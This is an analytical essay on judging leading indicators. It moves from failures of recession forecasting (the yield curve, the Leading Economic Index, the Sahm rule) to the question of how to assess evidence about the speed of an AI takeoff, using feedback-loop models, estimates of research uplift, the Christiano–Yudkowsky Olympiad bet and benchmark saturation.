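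Those financial data were the main problem. In the months before the recessions that began in 1973, 1980 and 1981, one-year Treasury yields were between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points above ten-year yields. In July 1990, one-year yields were 0.38 points below ten-year yields. The model was based on the earlier recessions, which had followed tight monetary policy, and tight policy moves interest rates. Policy was much less restrictive in 1990, and the downturn came with collapsing consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Persian Gulf.

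Adding more indicators would not have fixed this. Stock and Watson examined 45 indicators, and almost all did badly. The main exceptions included building permits, consumer expectations, help-wanted advertising and share prices. An index giving equal weight to 41 of the 45 forecast hardly better than a constant. Stock and Watson built thousands of alternative indexes and refitted their model with the best combination that excluded interest rates and exchange rates. From July to October 1990, the refitted model would have put the probability of recession six months later at 84% to 92%. But it would have given little warning of the recessions of 1969 and 1974, and ambiguous signals in 1979 and 1981.

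Stock and Watson acknowledged that they had found these indicators in hindsight, and that nobody had worked out how to identify them in advance. Some economists had seen the weakness before 1990. Wallis noted that Christopher Sims questioned in 1989 why three of the seven indicators depended on interest rates. His criticism carries more weight than a repair made afterwards, because he could not have known which recession was coming.

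### The warnings of 2022 to 2024

Three decades later, interest rates produced the opposite error. The Federal Reserve began raising short-term rates rapidly in March 2022 to bring down inflation. The ten-year Treasury yield fell below the two-year yield in July and below the three-month rate that autumn, and it stayed below the three-month rate until December 2024. In May 2023, the ten-year yield was about 1.7 percentage points below the three-month rate. In the New York Fed's probit model, that spread implies a 71% chance of recession a year later.

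The Leading Economic Index started signaling a recession in the summer of 2022. In January 2024, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) still warned of one and forecast that output would shrink in the second and third quarters. A month later the Conference Board withdrew the signal, although the index had just fallen for the 23rd month in a row, according to CUInsight's *Leading Economic Index no longer signals U.S. recession*.

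The withdrawal depended on the part of the recession rule that requires a decline to be broad. The index had fallen 3.0% in six months, or about 6% at an annual rate, which was still well beyond the threshold of −4.4% then in force. But The Conference Board's *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index* (2024) reports that six of the ten components had made positive contributions over those months, so the decline no longer met the breadth requirement. The Conference Board now expected growth to slow to nearly zero. Output instead grew at annual rates of around 3% or more in both quarters, and the NBER has dated no recession since the one in 2020.

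Economists have offered several explanations for the yield curve's false alarm. Investors may have expected lower inflation, rather than a recession, to bring short-term rates down. The Federal Reserve's large bond holdings probably held down long-term yields. Many households and companies had borrowed at low fixed rates before 2022, so higher rates took longer to hurt them. All of these are plausible, but economists cannot tell from a single episode how much each contributed.

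Critics of the leading index usually object to its makeup. Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm, argued that it relies too heavily on goods in an economy dominated by services, according to Sumability's *Leading Economic Index Crying Wolf on Recession, Says Ned Davis Research*. Half of the index's ten components concern manufacturing, orders or home building. These had often led the rest of the economy in the past, but after the pandemic, spending shifted back toward services while manufacturing was weak. The Conference Board's coincident index, which covers jobs and incomes across the economy, rose 1.0% in the six months to January 2024 while the leading index was falling.

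It is less clear how badly the two methods failed. A 71% forecast of recession leaves a 29% chance of no recession, so one outcome cannot refute it. The dozens of months of high probabilities also do not count as dozens of failed forecasts, because they all came from the same inversion. The Conference Board was more clearly wrong, because it predicted outright that output would shrink. The agreement between the two warnings was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because high short-term interest rates had helped produce both.

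### The Sahm rule in 2024

A third alarm came from the labor market. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a rule for recognizing a recession early enough to send households money automatically. The rule takes the average unemployment rate over the latest three months and subtracts the lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months. A difference of at least 0.5 percentage points indicates that a recession has begun. The rule is close to a coincident indicator, but it is useful because unemployment figures appear within days of the month's end, while the NBER committee often takes a year to announce a date.

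The Sahm rule had picked out every American recession since 1970 when applied to past data. In the report for July 2024, published on August 2, the unemployment rate was 4.3%. The three-month average was 4.13%, compared with a low of 3.60% a year earlier. The difference of 0.53 percentage points exceeded the rule's threshold of 0.50, so the rule triggered, but no recession followed.

Sahm herself said at the time that she did not think the economy was in recession. Unemployment usually climbs in a recession because employers cut jobs, and the people who lose them spend less, which leads to more job cuts. In 2024 much of the increase came from people entering the labor force, many of them immigrants, faster than employers could hire them. That also raises the unemployment rate, but it does not set off the same cycle of falling spending and job cuts.

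The Sahm rule had a clear mechanism and an excellent record, but it failed when something other than a recession raised the unemployment rate. An analyst could have noticed this in August 2024 by checking layoffs and the size of the labor force. By late November 2026, neither the Sahm rule nor the yield curve signaled a recession. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms on Nov. 24, Fed data show* (2026) reported that the ten-year yield was 0.28 percentage points above the two-year yield.

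### Replacing a component and rewriting the record

The publisher of an index can replace an indicator that stops working. The Conference Board did this in its first major overhaul of the leading index since 1996, which took effect on January 26, 2012. Most importantly, it removed real M2, a broad, inflation-adjusted measure of money in cash, bank accounts and similar holdings.

Levanon and colleagues found that M2 was among the worst of the index's ten components at signaling recessions, and that the index did better without it. About twenty years earlier, Stock and Watson had left money out of their alternative indexes because research had found that its relation to output was unstable, particularly in the 1980s.

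The replacement, the Leading Credit Index, combines six financial measures, including the gap between banks' borrowing costs and Treasury bill rates, a survey of whether banks are tightening their lending, and the balance of optimistic and pessimistic investors. The Conference Board used it for data from 1990 onward and kept M2 for earlier years. It also changed three other components, including a measure of slow deliveries, which it replaced with a survey of new orders.

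The new index has a better record on past recessions than the old one. It turned down 21 months before the recession that began after December 2007, compared with 5 months for the old index. Its average lead before recessions is 13.3 months, up from 10.5 for the old index, and in one test it gave no false signals, compared with three.

These gains are smaller than they look. The new index did not turn down before the recession of 1960–61, which the old one had led by ten months, and the average lead of 13.3 months leaves that recession out. Ward (2012), in *US leading index revision of questionable value*, objected to this on the day of the release. For the other seven recessions, all of the improvement in the average comes from those of 2001 and 2007. The old index also scored slightly better at two to three quarters ahead. The 21-month lead could not have warned anyone in 2006, because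 the new index did not exist yet.

Levanon and colleagues ran a real-time test. They reconstructed the data available in each of 187 months from January 1996 to July 2011, estimated any figures that would still have been missing, and forecast the coincident index. The new index reduced the average squared error in every comparison, by 10% to 47%. Replacing M2 with the credit index and changing nothing else reduced it by 7% to 23%.

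This is much better evidence than a good fit, but one flaw remains. Although the forecasts used only old data, the people who chose the components had lived through the 2008 credit crisis and knew that credit conditions had been important to watch. Removing this advantage would require using only components chosen before the test period began.

By that standard, the clean test of the revised index started in 2012. Since then there has been one long false alarm and one recession, which a pandemic caused and which no one could reasonably have predicted from data on credit or orders. That is too little evidence to judge the index. Keeping the old index would have been no safer, because one of its components no longer worked. The practical answer is to record both what the current formula would have shown and what earlier versions actually showed at the time.

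### Goodhart's law

A different problem arises when people try to influence the indicators, which no one was doing in the failures so far. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people now apply it to any measure that becomes a target.

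In the 1970s, for example, the Bank of England wanted to restrain spending and used the money supply as a guide to it. At times it penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow directly from investors and guaranteeing the repayment. These loans did not pass through bank deposits, so the penalty slowed the growth of the measured money supply more than it slowed borrowing and spending.

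How vulnerable an indicator is to manipulation depends on who can move it, what they would gain, and whether they can move it without also changing what it is meant to indicate. A central bank can invert the yield curve by raising short-term rates, but this also makes borrowing more expensive, so part of the link with recessions survives. When a bank relabels its lending, the measure of money changes without affecting spending, so none of the link between them survives. Combining many series helps if they would be hard to manipulate together, but does little if one action moves them all.

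Acting on a warning can also make an indicator look less reliable than it is. If a central bank cuts rates because the yield curve has inverted and thereby prevents a recession, the inversion will count as a false alarm even though the warning was useful. But this explanation can excuse any failed forecast, so anyone who uses it should be able to identify the action and show that it came in time. The Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2024, the month after the Sahm rule triggered, but output was already growing briskly.

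### Tests for any indicator

The following questions apply outside economics too:

- **Event:** What exactly is the indicator supposed to precede, and who decides when that has happened?
- **New cases:** How has it performed on events that came after someone fixed its formula, components and threshold?
- **Real-time data:** Would it have given the same warning with the figures available on the day?
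- **Errors:** What are its hit rate and false-alarm rate, and what share of its warnings would be false given how rare the event is?
- **Baseline:** Does it beat a simple forecast, such as the continuation of the recent trend?
- **Mechanism:** Why should it move first, and does that reason still hold?
- **Other causes:** What else could produce the same reading, and which additional data would reveal it?
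- **Independence:** Do the indicators that agree with it draw on separate evidence?
- **Incentives:** Who could move the measure without changing what it stands for?

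## How to judge an indicator without past takeoffs to test it on

The New York Fed could fit its yield-curve model to eight past recessions. No AI takeoff has happened yet, so no proposed indicator of takeoff speed has a known hit rate or false-alarm rate, and we won't know these rates until it is too late to act on them.

Forecasters can still use three weaker tests. They can use a model to work out how an indicator should behave in a fast takeoff and in a slow one, check whether the indicator moved before smaller past accelerations, and score predictions made in advance. All three tests require a way to express how much an observation should change someone's mind.

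### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = probability if takeoff is fast / probability if takeoff is slow

Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Here, "fast" means that AI goes from replacing human AI researchers to superintelligence in less than a year, and "slow" means that it takes longer or never gets there.

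However impressive a milestone is, it is weak evidence about takeoff speed if it was almost as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, and AI then proves a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians for a century. The forecaster had put the probability of such a proof by now at 95% if takeoff is going to be fast and 90% if it is going to be slow. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.90 or about 1.06, raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 25% to only 26%.

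The forecaster would have learned more if there had been no proof by now. The ratio would then have been 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5, which would have cut the probability to 14%.

A less spectacular observation would be that three successive advances of equal size each take less time than the one before, although the company's stock of chips has stayed the same. If the forecaster gives this a 40% probability in a fast takeoff and 5% in a slow one, it is 8 times as likely in a fast takeoff, and seeing it raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 25% to 73%.

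A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios from several signals only if the signals are independent evidence. Ten benchmark records from one new model are closer to one observation than to ten. A bigger problem is that all the probabilities in this example are judgments. An economist can count how often building permits fell before recessions, but a takeoff forecaster needs a theoretical model to predict what each kind of takeoff would look like.

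### A model of the feedback loop

Most formal work on the question starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI that helps to build its successors. They measure software by the training compute it takes to reach a given capability, so software has doubled when half the compute will do. A simple version of the model has two equations:

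growth rate of software = k × effort^λ / software^β

effort = labor^α × compute^(1 − α)

Labor is the work of human and AI researchers, and compute is the chips they run experiments on. Of the three exponents, λ measures the immediate payoff from more effort, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves, and α is the weight of labor relative to experiments. k is a constant.

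The returns parameter, r, is λ / β. Eth and Davidson define it as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is equivalent when growth is steady. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2, so software doubles twice each time cumulative effort doubles.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and ignore experiments for the moment by setting α to 1. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so labor rises in proportion to software. The first equation becomes

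growth rate of software = k × software^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, the added researchers cannot keep up with the growing difficulty of the work, and progress slows.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month and doubles its own efficiency after two papers. There are then two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and the doubling after that takes four researchers four and a half months to write eighteen papers. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Taken literally, the second case fits infinitely many doublings into eight months. In reality, r would fall toward zero as software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those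 are.

In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of 30 days, this gives:

| r | Second doubling (days) | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 120 | 240 | 480 | 930 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 54 | 73 | 98 | 296 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 |
| 1.5 | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 100 |
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 7.5 | 4.7 | 73 |

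With r at 0.7, progress slows from the first month, yet software still becomes 32 times as efficient in less than a year. Test scores would show very large gains during that year, much as they would with r at 1.5, so high scores would have a likelihood ratio not far from 1. The intervals between equal advances would be far more informative, because they lengthen when r is 0.7 and shorten when it is 1.5.

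### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
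| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image recognition figure, which they consider the most relevant of Epoch AI's, has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

Their best guess of r for today's AI software is about 1 to 4, higher than most of the estimates in the table. They adjust upward for two reasons, and think each could double the estimate. First, the gains from better training, better use of a finished model and faster running multiply one another. Second, measures of efficiency miss new abilities. Both adjustments rest on little data, so the lower half of the range has firmer support than the upper half.

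Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take software efficiency to have tripled each year, and research staff and chips to have roughly tripled as well, which gives an r of 1. The result is sensitive to the growth of software efficiency, for which they list several estimates. If effort triples annually, a tenfold yearly improvement in software implies an r of 2.1, a 2.5-fold improvement 0.8, and a 1.5-fold improvement 0.4. The growth of effort has also become uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

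These figures therefore fall on both sides of the threshold. They also mostly measure training compute, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a model.

### Compute bottlenecks

The estimates come from decades in which researchers had more chips every year. If the model includes experiments again and the stock of chips is fixed, the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to α × r > 1. If labor and experiments matter equally, α is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. Eth and Davidson make a similar correction by cutting their range for r to about 0.5 to 2. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

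But better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of software lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the compute term grows along with labor and the condition returns to r > 1. Researchers can also learn a lot from small models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully and stop them as soon as the answer was clear.

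The key question is whether useful experiments must keep growing with the leading models. If they must, cheaper training does not free up any chips. Eth and Davidson also concede that past researchers may have been picking easy ideas that became available at each new scale of computing, and that new ones would stop appearing if the hardware stopped growing.

The elasticity of substitution between two inputs measures how easily one can replace the other. The equation for effort above is a Cobb-Douglas function, which fixes this elasticity at 1. If labor and compute start with equal weight, and labor rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same, effort rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 2 it would rise about thirtyfold, but with an elasticity of 0.5 it would less than double, no matter how much labor was added.

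Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Until someone has a better estimate, measuring how much AI helps researchers is not enough to tell how much it speeds up research.

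### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

In her November 2026 article, Cotra works backwards through the model from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. She asks how much AI must be speeding up the company's researchers to explain this.

Cotra first separates effective compute into software and training compute. If training compute is growing no faster than before, software has to account for the whole acceleration. If each had contributed half of the earlier growth, doubling the overall growth rate would require software to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds, the factor would be 2.5. She uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it. This step assumes that a point on Anthropic's capability index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

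Next she assumes that labor and experiments matter equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, and that experiment compute has also stayed on its old path. Labor must then grow 4 to 9 times, the square of the software speedup.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra estimates, the necessary uplift is perhaps tenfold. The size of this step depends on r. Suppose λ is 1, and software that would have tripled in a year without AI's help has improved at twice that pace for six months. An initial uplift of 4 would then have to rise to about 7 if r is 2, or 12 if r is 1.

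Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. That agreement is only modest support, since people can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. With software responsible for half of the earlier growth and AI for all of the acceleration, the first steps give:

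| Speedup of overall progress | Speedup of software | Labor uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The most direct challenge has been to the assumption about experiment compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but a company also uses chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. In his version of the model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Tripling the pace with labor alone would take an uplift of about 7.4, but if experiment compute also triples, an uplift of 3 is enough. On his account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

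Tadepalli's objection matters for takeoff speed because chips are harder to multiply than software. An acceleration that depends on buying more chips could continue only as long as the money, power and factory capacity lasted. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds and produces superintelligence within a year, holds only if AI keeps increasing its own contribution.

### Is the loop strong enough?

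In September 2026, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He measures the loop with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which extends the condition on r to the present, when people still do much of the research:

loop strength = r × extra effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of software

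Each term is the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another. The loop keeps accelerating without more people or chips if the product of the terms is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points. With r at 1, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

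Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9% per point. The loop strength is then a little under 0.6. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and better labor does not raise total research effort one for one. In the same formula, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean AI had raised total effort by only about 30% to 60% over those 16 points.

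To support his estimate, Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) reports a similar conclusion from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last.

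Naam argued partly from the fact that he saw no sign of acceleration, but METR reported one less than six weeks later. In the model, a loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress, because part of each improvement returns as extra research effort, which produces further improvements. If the strength stays constant and training compute is fixed, software progress eventually runs 1 / (1 − strength) times as fast as it would without the loop. Naam's estimate implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make software progress 10% to 25% faster. Growth in training compute would add to this, but would still leave it far below the threefold speedup in Cotra's first step.

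If METR's central estimate is right and the speedup lasts, Naam underestimates the strength of the feedback loop. But a lasting threefold speedup requires a loop strength of at most about two-thirds, so it would not show that the loop can sustain itself. Naam could still be right if the speedup is temporary, if extra experiment compute caused much of it, or if the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range.

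Another reply is that the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to rise, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The latest return would exceed 15% per point if the uplift at Anthropic really rose from 4 to 12, labor counts for half of research effort, and the models behind those two reports were less than about 3.5 points apart. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the Cunningham team wrote that the effect of capability on algorithmic progress is the most uncertain link in the model, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

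The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues from mathematics, where AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Patel thinks AI research shares the features that made this possible, since researchers can check results and a tireless system can try many combinations of existing ideas. His argument is a good reason not to extrapolate from the past year's average. It is weaker evidence about r, because AI could become far better than people at finding improvements and still run out of improvements that fit on the available chips.

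Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies, but says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The evidence suggests the loop was still below 1 in 2026, but probably not by a factor of 5 to 10.

### Smaller accelerations and advance predictions

The acceleration at Anthropic can also be used to test indicators. An indicator that rose before the acceleration has passed a small version of the test used for recession indicators. The result is hard to interpret, though, because the cause of the acceleration changed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. A measure of how much AI helps researchers could therefore have missed the start of the acceleration and still be a good guide to what follows.

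Small accelerations can also mislead because they stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts," in which AI speeds up only part of the work. If a piece of code uses chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that. If training requires two processes and AI improves only one, that one needs fewer and fewer resources until the other uses nearly all of them, and further gains hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger boosts where results are easy to check, so the indicators that accelerate first may be the most likely to stall.

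Making predictions in advance removes some of the temptation to explain everything afterwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI would speed up AI research. Lifland and colleagues, who belong to the same group, estimate that METR's figures put the real acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. That counts in favor of the scenario's account of the feedback loop. But the group's later forecasts were slower. Before METR's report, even the group's most bullish member gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and the group found the new evidence very unexpected. A fair score has to include these later forecasts as well as the scenario.

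The question being scored also has to be about speed. Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. He could be right about the date even if the successor is only slightly better. A METR study from August 2025 included a question about a rate. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave 8%. Under the squared-error score that economists use for recession forecasts, where lower is better, the experts would get 0.64 and the superforecasters 0.85 if it happens, and 0.04 and 0.006 if it does not. It would take many such questions, not a single outcome, to show which group understands takeoff.

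### What an indicator would have to track

The model points to five quantities, few of which are visible from outside the companies:

- **The interval between equal advances, with compute held constant or subtracted.** This comes closest to distinguishing a loop above 1 from one below it. Outsiders would need to know how much compute each model took to train, and Cunningham and colleagues found little such data for models since 2024.
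- **The growth of research effort.** Without it, nobody can tell whether faster progress reflects a better return on research or simply more research. It includes staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. For the last of these, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on spending.
- **The extra research effort from each new model.** The total uplift since 2025 is an average over the past, whereas the condition for acceleration depends on what the next improvement will add.
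- **How far labor can replace experiments.** A company could give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
- **Whether gains spread beyond tasks that are easy to check.** Software for AI research could accelerate while abilities that matter to the wider economy do not, in which case a capabilities takeoff in one area would not bring an impact takeoff.

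Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish, among other things, what share of their AI research is done by AI and how they allocate compute. The compute figures would help fill the second gap. The research share is harder to interpret. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed, output rises tenfold at most, and raising the share to 95% would double that limit.

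## Single benchmark milestones

A benchmark milestone is a threshold on one test that AI crosses on a known date, such as a gold medal in a contest. Milestones are easy to follow, and companies announce them readily. But each one shows the level AI has reached, whereas the model of the feedback loop implies that the intervals between advances are more informative about takeoff speed. A milestone can still be evidence about takeoff speed if people with different theories of takeoff gave it different probabilities beforehand, but they have rarely done so.

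### The Olympiad disagreement

The clearest case began in 2021 as an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent researchers on the dangers of advanced AI. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, with AI transforming the economy for some years before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt one with little economic warning. They had trouble finding a near-term event they disagreed about. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that world output would double within some four-year period before the end of the world, or that someone would spend $10 trillion training one model, but neither question would be settled soon.

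Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which high school students try to solve six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. Yudkowsky suspected that automated theorem proving needed one key idea, after which results could come quickly. He also thought such events were very hard to predict, and so hard to rule out. Christiano thought forecasters understood AI well enough that an AI winning gold by 2025 should surprise them.

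*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the final terms of a bet on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. He wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard" (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50% and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, while a silver would change neither.

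These numbers imply that Christiano thought a gold medal was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it would not, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Four years without a gold medal would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

Google DeepMind came close in 2024, when two of its systems together earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the systems needed two to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini model read the problems in ordinary language, kept to the students' time limit and earned 35 points, which the contest's graders certified as gold-medal standard (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI had reached the same level (Jackson, 2025, *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math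 Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*). Neither company's model solved the sixth problem, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. But he conceded the gold, and *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the forecasting site Manifold, resolved to yes.

Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so a neutral observer who trusted them equally could have moved from 50% to 67% in Yudkowsky's favor. One commenter on Christiano's post thought this shift was far too large because neither man had put much work into the question. The commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05 instead of 2, which would move the observer from 50% to 51%. Christiano mostly agreed that a factor of two was unreasonable as a rule for others.

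The smaller figure is closer to right for takeoff. Christiano had warned that theorem proving had no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. Forecasters with no stake in the argument made the same mistake, so it wasn't specific to Christiano's theory. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Another commenter took Yudkowsky's side of the bet for different reasons and believed that most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%.

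The medal also arrived fairly gradually. An AI system had narrowly missed gold a year earlier, two companies won gold at the same contest, and traders on the Manifold market had put the chance above 80% months before. By then, gold was likely under either man's view. An observer had good reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but only slight reason to expect a faster takeoff once it came.

### Saturation

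Even a long series of scores on one test can give the wrong impression of how fast AI is improving. Suppose a model improves steadily, so that its odds of solving a typical question triple every year.

| Year | Odds of a right answer | Score | Gain over the year (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 27 | 3.6% | – |
| 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 6.4 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
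| 5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 15 |
| 6 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

Judged by the score alone, progress would appear to take off in the first three years and stall in the last two. The apparent stall is due to saturation, which happens when models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Researchers then replace them with harder ones, which start a new record on a different scale.

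People also misread the early part of the curve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says his forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

Converting scores to odds removes some of this distortion, but the measured acceleration can still depend heavily on the starting score. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best score at the end of 2024 as 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3, and the best score a year later as 40.7%. Todd gives 94% by September 2026. Starting from 2%, the odds of a right answer rose 34-fold in 2025 and 23-fold in roughly the next nine months, so progress on a log scale sped up by about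 a fifth. Starting from 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025, and progress then sped up more than fivefold.

### ARC-AGI and the test setup

The ARC-AGI tests are puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a pattern and must apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., May 2025) reported that o3 scored 3%. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver explores small game-like environments without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1% at launch.

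ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were both close to saturation by November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The setup is the software around a model, which determines, for example, what the model can remember and which tools it can use. With the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with that setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), so which company seems to be ahead depends on the setup. If the setup improves between two dates, a score can rise by tens of points with no change in the model.

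Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to at least 79% in eight months, while the two ARC-AGI-2 scores are a year and a half apart. This difference doesn't establish acceleration, because the two tests have no common scale and nobody can tell from two scores when most of the rise on ARC-AGI-2 happened.

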